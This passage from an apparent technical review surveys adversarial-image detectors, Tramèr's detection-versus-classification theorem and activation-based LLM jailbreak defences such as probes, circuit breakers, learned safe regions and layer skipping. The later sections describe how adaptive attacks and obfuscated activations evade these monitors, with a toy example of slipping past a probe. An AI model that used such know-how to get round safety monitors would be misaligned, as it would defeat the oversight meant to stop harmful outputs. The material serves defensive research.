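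So they measured the slope over a wider area. At each step the attack tries 20,000 random changes to the image, with a typical size of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, and uses them to estimate the average local gradient. The jumps mostly average out, leaving the general direction in which the loss rises. Over 100 steps this comes to two million random changes per image. That takes a lot of computation, but Athalye and colleagues had already argued that slowing attacks down does not make a defence more robust.

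Accuracy fell from 13.1% to 0% for the network without adversarial training, and from 50.0% to 0.16% for the network with it. As with thermometer encoding, adversarial training would have worked better with an ordinary activation function, which kept 43.6% accuracy in Xiao and colleagues' own tests. The adversarial training had used PGD, which could not search across the jumps, so the network had hardly ever trained on the images that later fooled it.

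## Why detecting adversarial images is nearly as hard as classifying them

So far, researchers have shown that detectors are weak by attacking them, which takes time and skill. Florian Tramèr, who led the 2020 study of adaptive attacks, found a check that doesn't require an attack. His paper *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* compares two hypothetical defences for CIFAR-10. The first is a classifier that labels 90% of images correctly even if an attacker changes every colour value by up to 4 on the 0-to-255 scale. The second can also reject images, and it is robust on 90% of them against changes of up to 8.

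The best real classifier at the time managed about 79% with changes of up to 4, so researchers would immediately doubt the claim about classification. They would find the claim about detection harder to judge, because most of them considered detection easier. Tramèr proved that the two claims are equivalent, apart from computing time.

### Turning a detector into a classifier

As before, a detector $D$ is robust at distance $\epsilon$ on an image $x$ with correct label $y$ if it answers $y$ on $x$ itself and either $y$ or "reject" on every image within $\epsilon$ of it. From $D$, Tramèr builds a classifier $F$ that never rejects. Given an image $\hat x$, $F$ works like this:

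1. Run $D$ on $\hat x$. If $D$ gives a label, output that label.
2. If $D$ rejects $\hat x$, search all images within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ for one that $D$ accepts, and output the label $D$ gives it.
3. If there is no such image, output a random label.

Suppose $D$ is robust on $x$ at distance $\epsilon$, and an attacker moves $x$ by at most $\epsilon/2$ to get $\hat x$. If $D$ accepts $\hat x$, it must assign the label $y$, because $\hat x$ is within $\epsilon$ of $x$.

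If $D$ rejects $\hat x$, the search in step 2 is certain to find something, because the original image $x$ lies within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ and $D$ accepts it. The search may come across some other accepted image $x'$ first. But going from $x$ to $x'$ directly can't be longer than going by way of $\hat x$, which is the triangle inequality:

$$d(x,x')\;\le\; d(x,\hat x)+d(\hat x,x')\;\le\;\frac{\epsilon}{2}+\frac{\epsilon}{2}\;=\;\epsilon$$

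So $x'$ is also within $\epsilon$ of $x$, where $D$ either answers $y$ or rejects. Since $D$ accepted $x'$, it must have labelled it $y$, so $F$ gives the right answer without access to the original image.

For example, a detector might be robust on a picture of a cat to changes of up to 8 per colour value. An attacker changes each value by up to 4, and the detector rejects the result. $F$ then searches every image within 4 of the attacked one. These include the original cat, and all are within 8 of it, so the detector labels none of them "truck".

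The argument holds for each image separately, so if $D$ is robust on 90% of images at distance $\epsilon$, then $F$ labels at least 90% correctly under any attack within $\epsilon/2$. $F$ is also at least as accurate as $D$ on unaltered images, since it copies every label that $D$ gives.

Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes. Suppose a sender transmits each binary digit three times, as 000 or 111. If noise flips one or two digits, the receiver can detect the error, because the result is neither 000 nor 111. But the receiver can correct only one flipped digit, by choosing whichever of 000 and 111 is closer to the result. In general, a code that detects a given number of errors can correct half as many.

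### The converse

Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier $C$ robust at $\epsilon/2$ can be turned into a detector robust at $\epsilon$. The detector runs $C$ on $\hat x$ and searches within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ for an image that $C$ labels differently. If it finds one, it rejects $\hat x$. Otherwise it outputs $C$'s label.

Suppose this detector accepted an altered image $\hat x$ that is within $\epsilon$ of $x$ and that $C$ mislabels. Then $C$ must give the same wrong label to every image within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$, including the image halfway between $x$ and $\hat x$. But the halfway image is also within $\epsilon/2$ of $x$, where $C$ is robust and labels images correctly, so the detector cannot have accepted $\hat x$.

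Building a detector from $C$ lowers accuracy on unaltered images to $C$'s accuracy under attack, because the detector rejects legitimate images close to a boundary between labels. A detector built from the 79% classifier would reject or mislabel 21% of ordinary photographs.

Tramèr states the converse for any distance measure, but the proof needs a point halfway between two inputs, and not every measure guarantees one. For L2 and L-infinity, the average of two images is such a point. Edit distance, a common measure for text, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into another. The words "cat" and "dog" are three edits apart, and no string is within one and a half edits of both.

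In *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) proved a more general version of this result for two-label classification under distances such as L2 and L-infinity. They also showed that for some data no detector can improve on the factor of two.

Their main objection was that this definition of robustness lets a detector reject any altered image without penalty, however small the change. Their example was CCAT, an MNIST defence that rejects under 2% of unaltered images and is robust on 75.5% of test images against changes of up to 0.4. For 99.3% of the test images, it rejects some version changed by 0.02 or less. In a self-driving car, rejecting a slightly smudged road sign may require a person to take over.

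Suppose instead that the detector must label every change correctly up to a share $\alpha$ of the limit, and may reject only larger ones. Choosing the best setting in the theorem of Chen and colleagues, the underlying classifier has to be robust at distance

$$\epsilon'=\frac{1+\alpha}{2}\,\epsilon$$

With $\alpha=0$ this is half the limit, as in Tramèr's result. With $\alpha=\tfrac12$ it is three quarters of the limit, and with $\alpha=1$ rejection no longer helps. So detectors have a twofold advantage only if they are allowed to reject images that are almost unchanged.

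### What "inefficient" means

Nobody could use $F$ in practice, because the search in step 2 is too large. For a CIFAR-10 detector with a limit of 8, it covers every image within 4 of $\hat x$. Each of the 3,072 colour values can be set nine ways, giving more than $10^{2900}$ images. Following the detector's gradient would be much faster, but it might miss the images the detector accepts, and an attacker could choose an $\hat x$ that makes it miss them.

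Marro and Lombardi (*Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, 2023) proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any image within a fixed distance of a given image gets a different label from the network. No known method solves every case of such a problem quickly, and most computer scientists believe none exists. If "reject" counts as one more label, the problem in step 2 is the same as theirs.

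The proof covers the worst case, using networks built to encode logical formulas. On small networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, a combination of seven ordinary attacks overestimated the distance to the nearest differently labelled image by only 2% to 5% on average. Finding that image may therefore be easier on many real detectors than the theorem suggests, but a low average error is no guarantee against an attacker who picks the hard cases.

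Most researchers already assume that robust classifiers are possible, since people recognise slightly altered photographs without trouble. Tramèr argues that his proof adds to this by showing how to build one, $F$, from a particular trained detector by adding a search. $F$ takes longer than the age of the universe to label one picture, but all the extra computation happens during labelling, so $F$ needs no more training data than the detector did.

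A lack of data seems to hold robust classifiers back more than a lack of computing power. Schmidt and colleagues proved in 2018 that, for one synthetic task, a robust classifier needs more training examples than an ordinary one, however much computation it uses. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training can already reach 100% accuracy on attacked training images, but accuracy on attacked test images stays far lower. Tramèr knew of no way to turn extra computation into more robustness, and concluded that a claim about a robust detector should be as surprising as the claim it implies about a robust classifier.

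This step rests on experience, and there are exceptions. Tramèr cites artificial tasks for which a robust classifier exists but is hard to compute. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, proved that for some tasks a defence that does extra computation after seeing the input is stronger than any fixed model trained with the same resources. They built these tasks from cryptographic tools for the proof, and the tasks allow many valid answers. The result makes it less safe to assume in general that computation cannot help, but it gives no particular reason to think that a simple statistical test on CIFAR-10 activations is a breakthrough.

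Results about classifiers that hold regardless of computing power also carry over to detectors. If every sufficiently accurate classifier must fail on some share of images at distance $\epsilon$, every equally accurate detector must fail on at least that share at $2\epsilon$. (The paper gives $\epsilon/2$ here, which does not follow from the theorem.)

### Fourteen published claims

Tramèr applied the check to 14 published detectors. Many papers report only false positive rates and missed attacks, so he worked out the share of images on which a detector claims to be robust from

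$$\text{robust share}\;\ge\;1-(\text{misclassified}+\text{wrongly flagged}+\text{missed attacks})$$

This is a cautious estimate, since an image that fails in two ways counts twice. Raghuram and colleagues proposed a detector in 2021 and tested it on CIFAR-10. Their classifier mislabelled 5% of unaltered images, and the detector wrongly flagged up to 20% of legitimate images and missed up to 19% of attacks with an L2 distortion of up to 4. The two together handle at least $100-5-20-19=56\%$ of images correctly. By the theorem, there is a classifier that is right on at least 56% of images under attacks with an L2 distortion of up to 2. The best classifier Tramèr knew of was right on 10%.

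The table gives this result and those for the detectors from earlier sections and one by Miller and colleagues (2019). Limits are L-infinity on the 0-to-255 scale unless marked L2.

| Detector | Dataset | Limit | Robust share implied by the detector's results | Best known classifier at half the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues (LID) | MNIST | 4.2 (L2) | at least 99% | 72% |
| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 2.7 (L2) | at least 43% | 36% |
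| Miller and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 2.9 (L2) | at least 75% | 30% |
| Raghuram and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 4.0 (L2) | at least 56% | 10% |
| Lee and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 20 | at least 81% | 59% |
| Li and colleagues (generative classifier) | CIFAR-10 | 26 | at least 80% | 44% |
| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 8 | at least 66% | 79% |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet | 10 | at least 76% | 30% |

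The results for 12 of the 14 detectors implied a classifier more robust than any known. Tramèr calls the implied classifiers far superior, which is fair for nine of them, where the gap in robust accuracy is 11 points or more. For the other three the gap is 7 points or less, and in one case the implied robust accuracy is only 7%, against a known 5%. In the 2021 workshop version of *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, he examined 13 detectors and found that 10 implied a classifier more robust than any known.

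None of the designers had claimed a breakthrough in classification. Tramèr compares this to a sign that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses to spot wrong mathematical proofs, where the method seems to give a much stronger result that the authors never mention. The most likely explanation is that most designers had tested their detectors only against a few fixed attacks. The check treats those results as if they covered every attack within the limit. Some of the designers had not claimed that much, but a user would need the detector to work against all such attacks.

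Roth's detector, one of the two exceptions, passes the check because its 66% is below the best classifier's 79%. Logit matching later reduced its detection rate to zero, so passing the check does not prove that a detector is robust. The outcome also depends on which results go into the formula. Roth and colleagues' headline figures against PGD give about 94%, which would have failed the check.

Results for certified defences support the factor of two. Certified defences come with a mathematical proof that no change within a set limit can fool them, so weak attacks cannot inflate their figures. On CIFAR-10, a certified classifier by Zhang and colleagues withstood changes of up to 4 on 39% of images, and a certified detector by Sheikholeslami and colleagues withstood changes of up to 8 on 37%. When both limits were doubled, the figures were 33% and 32%. Being able to reject images therefore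 let these defences withstand roughly twice the distortion.

### What the proof assumes

The proof needs a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, a fixed limit on how far the attacker can move an image, and a correct label that stays the same for every image within that limit.

Some attacks on images already lack a suitable distance. An adversarial patch is a small area of the picture the attacker can change completely, like a sticker on a road sign. The usual measure of an attack's size is the area of the patch. If one attacker puts a sticker in the top left corner and another adds one in the bottom right, both changes are small, but a single patch covering both would have to cover the whole picture. This violates the triangle inequality, so the proof fails.

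A distortion limit can also be large enough to let an attack change an image's true label. Raghuram and colleagues tested their MNIST detector against attacks with an L2 distortion of up to 8.9, which is more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class. With that much distortion, an attacker can often turn a real 7 into a real 1, and no detector can both flag that image as an attack and accept the same image as a natural 1.

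Both defences must also be fixed before the attack. In *Two Heads are Better than One*, Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023) instead studied defenders who train after seeing the altered test images. Using Tramèr's classifier-to-detector step, they showed that letting these defenders reject images could triple the distortion they can tolerate, though the method may fail to find a suitable model. They too noted that a limit on the changes was critical.

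### Why the theorem does not settle the case of text

Edit distance is a suitable distance for text. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) explains that it satisfies all the axioms of a metric, including symmetry and the triangle inequality. But jailbreaks have no limit on this distance, because an attacker who wants a model's help with something harmful can write any text of any length.

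Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, trace this to a difference in what counts as a successful attack. If an attacker turns a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, a classifier that labels it "dog" is correct. Attacks on image classifiers therefore limit distortion to ensure that the picture still shows a cat. A harmful answer from a language model is a failure whatever the input looked like, so the attacker has no original to stay close to.

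If the limit were very high, any harmless request could be changed into any harmful one without exceeding it, so no detector could meet the definition of robustness, just as none could on MNIST with a limit of 8.9. The theorem would still be true, but it would apply only to detectors that cannot exist. Even a low limit is awkward, because changing a single word can turn a harmless request into a harmful one.

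The reduction carries over to text if the number of edits is limited and edits within that limit don't change whether a request is harmful. Suppose a detector passes unaltered harmless requests and flags every text within ten edits of a harmful one. A classifier could then search within five edits of any text for one that the detector passes, and answer "harmless" if it finds one and "harmful" if not. By the same reasoning as before, it would be right about both kinds of request after up to five edits. But Rando and colleagues note that researchers have largely avoided such bounded problems for language models, so there is no long record of robust text classifiers to compare a detector's claimed robustness with.

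Some defences limit how much text an attacker can add so that they can guarantee detection. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023) describes *erase-and-check*, which removes parts of a prompt and runs a safety filter on what is left. If an attacker has added text up to a certain length to a harmful prompt, one of the shortened versions is the original, so the method flags the altered prompt whenever the filter would have flagged the original. With a filter based on Llama 2, this guarantee covered 92% of the harmful prompts tested. The number of versions to check grows quickly when the additions can be anywhere in the prompt.

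*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) offers a guarantee against attacks that change up to a set number of tokens, the words or word fragments that a language model reads. The defence classifies many random samples of a prompt's tokens. If an attacker has changed 5 tokens out of 100, a sample of 10 contains none of the changed tokens 58% of the time, compared with 3% for a sample of 50. But smaller samples give the classifier less information. The guarantee doesn't cover attacks that change more tokens than the limit, and a jailbreaker can rewrite the whole request.

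Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved a different theorem that applies to text and does not require a measure of distance between inputs. Under a standard kind of cryptographic assumption, for some language models, no fast filter can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. The proof hides the harmful request in a puzzle that takes a known amount of computation to solve. The model has time to solve it, but a much faster filter does not. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that their model may behave in contrived ways, so the theorem does not show that filters for ordinary language models must fail.

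Their theorem also assumes that the filter lacks full access to the model's architecture and weights while it runs. A detector that reads activations does not meet this assumption, because it uses the model's own computation and might detect the request after the model has solved the puzzle. The theorem does not rule out such a detector, but it does not show that one would work.

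## Jailbreak defences that read or reshape activations

Since 2024, researchers have built many defences that use a language model's activations. At each layer, the model computes a list of activations for every token of text, 4,096 numbers in the small open model Llama 2 7B, and these depend on that token and the ones before it. The model uses the last layer's activations at the latest token to choose the next token, adds that to the text and repeats. The designer of a jailbreak detector must choose a layer, as with image detectors, and also which tokens to read and whether to look at the user's prompt, the model's answer or both.

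Image detectors such as Metzen's side network were built to detect tampering, whereas most jailbreak probes learn to separate harmful text from harmless text. These probes should flag an undisguised harmful request and let through a harmless one, however oddly worded.

### Probes for harmful content

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations, and the simplest kind is a weighted sum. If $x$ is the list of activations for one token, the probe computes

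$$p=\sigma(w^\top x+b),\qquad \sigma(s)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

and $p$ serves as the probability that the text is harmful. Training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ from labelled examples and leaves the language model unchanged. Running the probe costs very little, because the model has already computed $x$. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, give an example with 46 layers of 4,096 activations each. A probe on all of them needs about 377,000 operations per token, while running a separate model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion.

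What a probe learns depends on the layer. *NeuroBreak* (2025) reports that linear probes for harmfulness were 76% accurate in a shallow layer and up to 93% accurate in later ones. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) examines what two probes had learned. A probe on a middle layer separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUC of 93.3%. It blocked 89 of 100 plainly worded harmful prompts, but none of 300 prompts from an adaptive attack. A probe on an early layer had an AUC of only 64.3% on harm, but 86.6% at telling apart two collections of harmless prompts, so it had mostly learned to recognise topics.

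The choice of tokens matters most for long prompts. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their probes read one middle layer at every token of the prompt and combine the token scores into one. Averaging them works badly. Suppose 20 tokens of a 10,000-token prompt contain a harmful request and score 5, while the rest score −1. The average is about −0.99, and the request disappears in the surrounding text. Taking the highest single score would catch it, but one odd token could then flag a harmless prompt. The design they selected averages over every run of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest average:

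$$\max_t\;\frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t}\alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t}\alpha_j}$$

Here $v_j$ is the score of token $j$, and $\alpha_j$ is a weight that the probe computes from the token's activations. In the example, a run inside the harmful request averages 5.

If the probe's score passes a threshold, the system can refuse or take another protective step instead of answering. Kramár and colleagues also tried two thresholds. Prompts that score below the lower one pass, prompts that score above the upper one count as harmful, and a full language model decides on the rest. When Gemini 2.5 Flash judged 8% of the prompts, the error rate was lower than for either the probe or Flash alone, although the error bars were wide. Google has since put probes into Gemini, but Kramár and colleagues write that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

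Cunningham and colleagues, at Anthropic, read the answer as well as the prompt, because an answer can reveal what a prompt disguised. Their probe uses the activations of all layers together and scores each token as the model produces it. This makes training awkward. The training labels apply to whole exchanges, but a harmful exchange often begins harmlessly, and a probe that had to call every token of it harmful would learn to distrust ordinary openings. They therefore average the raw scores over 16 tokens to get $\bar z_t$, and weight the loss at each token by

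$$w_t=\frac{\exp(\bar z_t/\tau)}{\sum_{t'}\exp(\bar z_{t'}/\tau)}$$

where $\tau$ is a constant, set to 1. Suppose the averaged score is −3 in the harmless opening of a harmful exchange and 3 where the harmful content appears. Comparing one token from each place, the opening gets only 0.25% of the weight, so the probe pays almost nothing for calling it harmless. In a harmless exchange, the same weighting makes a confident false alarm expensive, which is appropriate because a single alarm can end the answer.

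When the probe's score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a second classifier, a language model that Anthropic trained to recognise harmful exchanges. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's raw score plus 0.45 times the second classifier's. On about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts, the attack success rate was about 1.4% with the probe alone, and higher with probes that read fewer layers. The attempts were a fixed set, so this result does not show how well the probe resists attackers who adapt to it. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the language-model classifiers did, perhaps because it too had partly learned to recognise topics.

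### Distance from ordinary prompts

A probe needs examples of harmful text, but another family of detectors learns only what ordinary prompts look like and flags prompts that differ, as Feinman's density estimate and Ma's LID did for images. The detector in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares each new prompt with a fixed collection of harmless and openly malicious prompts. At every layer, it ranks the collection by closeness to the new prompt's activations and records the rank of the nearest harmless prompts. Over four layers, an ordinary prompt might give 1, 1, 1, 1, while a jailbreak might give 9, 8, 3, 1 because its activations start near the malicious prompts and move towards the harmless ones as the model is led to comply.

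They then fit an outlier detector to the sequences from harmless prompts alone. If a new prompt's sequence is unusual, the system blocks the prompt before the model answers. On Llama 2 7B, the method caught 95% of jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 5% of ordinary prompts. It flagged only 2% of a harder set of harmless prompts that contain alarming words, such as a question about Harry Potter's criminal history. Detectors that respond to vocabulary often flag such prompts.

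Zhang and colleagues also attacked their own detector with full knowledge of it. It still caught 85% of the attacks on another model, Vicuna 7B. This is better evidence than a test on standard attacks, but the LID detector also withstood an attack by its own designers, and others later evaded it.

Zhang and colleagues also list the detector from *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) among those that need no jailbreak examples. On LLaVA, a model that processes pictures as well as text, its lowest AUC on any of five existing attacks was 99.97%. A competing detector, which uses gradients, had an AUC of 100% on one of the attacks and 5.6% on another, far worse than guessing. Good results on five attacks are therefore limited evidence that a detector will catch unknown ones.

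### Closeness to refusal

Safety training has already taught most language models to refuse harmful requests, and some detectors use this. Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *HiddenDetect*, collect the words that vision-language models use when they refuse, such as "sorry" and "cannot". They build a vector $r$ with a 1 for each of these tokens and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary. At each layer $l$, they take the activations of the prompt's last token and convert them into one score per vocabulary token, $h_l$, using the matrix that the model normally applies only after its last layer. They then compute

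$$F_l=\frac{h_l\cdot r}{\|h_l\|\,\|r\|}$$

which is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. Suppose the vocabulary has only "sorry", "cannot", "sure" and "the", so that $r=(1,1,0,0)$. Scores of $(4,3,1,1)$ give a similarity of 0.95, and scores of $(1,0,4,3)$ give 0.14.

Jiang and colleagues chose the layers by comparing a few safe and unsafe prompts. They kept the range of layers in which the gap between the two groups was wider than at the last layer, mostly in the middle of the network. A prompt's score is the area under the curve of $F_l$ over those layers, and the system classifies the prompt as unsafe if the score passes a threshold. The method needs no training. Its average detection AUC over four test sets was 92.2% for LLaVA and 82.6% for Qwen-VL.

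The same measurements suggest that the detector has the least evidence when a jailbreak is most effective. Jailbreak prompts produced a weaker refusal signal than direct harmful requests, and the signal peaked in later layers. Jailbreaks with later peaks worked more often. Zhang and colleagues later reduced the detector's detection rate to nearly zero with attacks designed against it.

### A learned safe region

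Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, go beyond detection and correct the activations. Their method, SaP (for Safety Polytope), takes the activations $h$ at one layer and passes them through a small trained layer that produces a list of features $f(h)$, most of them zero. It then checks them against $K$ learned conditions:

$$\phi_k^\top f(h)\le\xi_k\qquad k=1,\dots,K$$

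Each condition sets a flat boundary in feature space, and activations count as safe only if they satisfy every condition. Training uses the activations at the last token of each example. The loss increases when a safe example violates any condition, or when an unsafe example doesn't clearly violate the condition assigned to it.

While the model writes an answer, SaP checks the activations before each new token. If they lie outside the region, it looks for the nearest point inside and lets the model continue from there:

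$$\min_{h'}\|h'-h\|_1\quad\text{subject to}\quad \phi_k^\top f(h')\le\xi_k\ \text{for all }k$$

As a simple example, suppose the activations are two numbers that serve directly as features, with limits of 2 and 1. The point $(1,3)$ exceeds the second limit, so SaP moves it to $(1,1)$. The point $(1,0.5)$ exceeds neither, so SaP leaves it unchanged.

Chen and colleagues trained SaP on text from the three attack methods that worked best on each model and tested it on nine methods. The average attack success rate fell from 12.9% to 0.3% on Llama 2 7B, from 55.8% to 3.3% on Ministral 8B and from 27.6% to 11.8% on Qwen2 1.5B. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, barely changed. When they used the same learned region to reject requests instead of correcting activations, Ministral's MMLU score fell from 63.4% to 28.5%. The region evidently excluded many harmless exam questions,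 but the correction was mild enough that the model could still answer them.

An ordinary neural network classified text on Llama 2 more accurately than SaP's region (97.3% against 91.2%), but defended the model less well when it guided the same kind of correction. Test accuracy was therefore a poor guide to a detector's value in a defence. SaP also made Ministral produce incoherent text under many attacks, which keeps attack success low without a proper refusal. Zhang and colleagues do not count SaP among the detectors that withstand adaptive attacks.

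### Features that people can read

One activation often responds to several unrelated ideas, which makes it hard to tell why a probe has flagged something. A sparse autoencoder recodes the activations as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, in the hope that each will stand for one recognisable concept. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) gives the standard form:

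$$z=g(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations for one token, $z$ is the longer list of features, and $g$ is a function such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the matrices and constants so that $\hat h$ is close to $h$ while few entries of $z$ are active. A classifier or a written rule can then use $z$ to trigger a block when certain features are active.

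*ConceptGuard* (2025) uses these features to find concepts related to jailbreaks, and recommends shallow layers for the first pass because their features are simpler. The concepts it finds are hard to use. Most features were almost never active. A language model sorted the rest into meaningful and meaningless ones from the tokens linked to each, and many of the meaningful ones still mixed several ideas. This makes it difficult to write a rule that blocks one idea without blocking others.

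*Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (2026), a follow-up to SaP, learns safety boundaries in the space of sparse features. Training produced two flat boundaries, whereas Chen and colleagues needed 20 or 30 on the original activations. The paper calls this suggestive evidence that the line between safe and unsafe text is simple in that space. The result shows how well the features separate existing examples, but not whether an attacker could move text across the two boundaries.

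### Detecting jailbreaks layer by layer

Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, published in February 2026, trained a separate classifier for each layer. For one layer, they stack the activations of many prompts into a block of numbers $X_{ntj}$, where $n$ is the prompt, $t$ the token and $j$ the position in the list of activations. They then approximate the block as a sum of 20 simple patterns:

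$$X_{ntj}\approx\sum_{r=1}^{20}a_{nr}\,b_{tr}\,c_{jr}$$

The 20 numbers $a_{n1},\dots,a_{n20}$ summarise prompt $n$, and a small classifier for each layer learns to use them to tell jailbreaks from benign prompts. For a new prompt, the patterns $c$ convert the activations at each layer into 20 numbers, from which that layer's classifier estimates the probability that the prompt is a jailbreak. If the probability is above 0.7, the model skips that layer while answering.

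The defence was tested on a version of Llama 3.1 8B with its refusals removed, so that the model's own safety training would not affect the results. Skipping layers stopped 78 of 100 jailbreak prompts and left the answers to 94 of 100 benign prompts intact. Skipping only the attention part of a layer, which moves information between tokens, stopped 61. Jailbreak prompts counted as stopped if the answers were truncated, repetitive or incoherent. The paper doesn't report how often the same prompts succeeded without the defence, so the effect of skipping is hard to judge. The training and test jailbreaks also trace back to the same public collection. They are mostly role-play and instructions to ignore the rules, and include no optimised attacks.

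The classifiers could separate the two kinds of prompt in early layers, where *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* found that a probe detected little about harm. They may therefore be responding more to a jailbreak's style than to its content. If so, they are the closest equivalent in language-model research to adversarial-image detectors, because they detect signs of manipulation.

### Circuit breakers

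Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, build the defence into the model's own weights, so there is no detector and no threshold. Training uses two sets of text. One contains harmful answers, with the requests that led to them removed so that the model does not simply refuse. The other contains ordinary conversations and, for models that already refuse, examples of refusals. A frozen copy of the original model provides the activations for comparison. If $h$ stands for the original model's activations on some text and $h'$ for those of the model in training, the two losses are

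$$L_s=\max\!\left(0,\;\frac{h\cdot h'}{\|h\|\,\|h'\|}\right)\ \text{(harmful text)}\qquad L_r=\|h-h'\|_2\ \text{(ordinary text)}$$

The first loss is 1 when the activations still point the same way as before, and 0 once they are at right angles or beyond. For example, an original state of $(3,4)$ and a new state of $(4,-3)$ give a loss of 0. The second loss keeps activations on ordinary text where they were. At step $t$ of $T$, training minimises

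$$\alpha\Big(1-\frac{t}{2T}\Big)L_s+\alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}\,L_r$$

so it begins by disrupting harmful states and ends by giving both losses equal weight.

Zou and colleagues applied the losses at layers 10 and 20 of Llama 3 8B. When the trained model starts a harmful answer, its activations move away from the states that would produce the rest of it, and the text usually becomes incoherent. In one test, they gave the model the opening words of a harmful answer. Its activations diverged sharply from the original model's, starting at layer 10, before it generated any text.

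The claim for circuit breakers is that they work against unseen attacks, because the states that produce a harmful answer do not depend on the attack that caused them. Across ten test settings, average attack success fell from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama 3 8B and from 76.7% to 9.8% on Mistral 7B, while scores on tests of general ability fell by less than 1%. Independent tests found much weaker protection. Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, reached 100% success by changing the numbers that encode the input, which requires access to the model's internals. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) recorded 54.2% success for automated attacks spread over several turns.

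Zou and colleagues also compared circuit breakers with probes trained on the same data. The probes read one layer at every token of the answer, and if any token was flagged, the system stopped and gave a refusal instead. On Llama 3, average attack success over five settings was 32.6% with no added defence, 9.0% with a linear probe, 6.8% with a small neural network probe and 3.1% with circuit breakers. The attackers did not know about the probes, so the comparison favours the probes. Each of the three defences raised the refusal rate on a sample of ordinary chats from 2.2% to 6.2%.

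### How the families compare with the image detectors

Zou and colleagues point out that circuit breakers would not protect an image classifier, because none of its labels is harmful in itself. Most of the pairings in the table fail for a related reason.

| Jailbreak defence | What it reads or changes | Nearest image-era defence | Where the pairing breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe for harmful content | One layer or all layers, at every token of the prompt or answer | Metzen and colleagues' side network | The probe learns harmful against harmless text, and should flag a harmful request that nobody has altered |
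| Outlier detector | Nearest neighbours of the prompt at every layer | Ma and colleagues' LID | LID measures how neighbours spread out; the jailbreak detector also uses whether they are harmless or malicious |
| Similarity to refusal | Middle layers, last token of the prompt | Grosse and colleagues' additional class for adversarial images | The model already refuses harmful requests; the image classifier had to learn its additional class from attacks |
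| Learned safe region | One layer, before each new token | Lee and colleagues' Mahalanobis distance, with PixelDefend for the correction | The region comes from both safe and unsafe examples, and the correction moves activations instead of pixels |
| Sparse features | Recoded activations of one token | Li and Li's principal directions | Designers want features with a meaning that people can check |
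| Skipping suspicious layers | All layers, over the whole prompt | Yun and colleagues' layer-by-layer comparison | The defence changes how the model computes its answer instead of rejecting the input |
| Circuit breakers | The model's weights, through its activations on harmful text | Adversarial training, which is not a detector | Training uses harmful answers and generates no attacks |

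## Three views of what the image record predicts

Jailbreak defences resemble the image detectors only loosely, and researchers disagree about what the detectors' failure implies for them. One view is that attackers who know about an activation-based defence will evade it, as they did the image detectors. Another is that misuse is a different problem, because the people who misuse a language model have less access to it and need more from it. A third is that the image record mainly shows poor testing, so it predicts exaggerated claims but doesn't show that every defence must fail. The views overlap, and Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, who broke many of the image defences, have co-written papers that support both the first and the third.

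### The precedent carries over

A probe's score depends on the activations, which depend on the input. Anyone with the weights can therefore compute the score for any input, as Carlini and Wagner did when they merged a classifier and its detector into one function. Reading the hidden layers gives the detector better information, but an attacker with the weights can compute the same activations.

Rando, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues apply the image precedent directly to circuit breakers and related defences, which try to find and block the internal states behind unwanted behaviour. They write that similar methods once detected adversarial images but "ultimately proved vulnerable to newer attacks". They also think language models are harder to defend than image classifiers, because a jailbreaker can write anything. They add that researchers have still not solved even the "toy" problem of defending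 against tiny changes to images.

However, an attacker gains nothing by evading a jailbreak probe if the model then stops being helpful. In *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2024) therefore ask whether an attacker can make the activations look harmless and still get harmful behaviour. Suppose a layer has only two activations, the model gives harmful help whenever their sum is above 4, and a probe flags any state whose first activation is above 2. The model gives harmful help in both $(4,1)$ and $(1,4)$, but the probe flags only $(4,1)$. If the probe instead flagged every state whose sum is above 4, no state could evade it and still produce harmful help.

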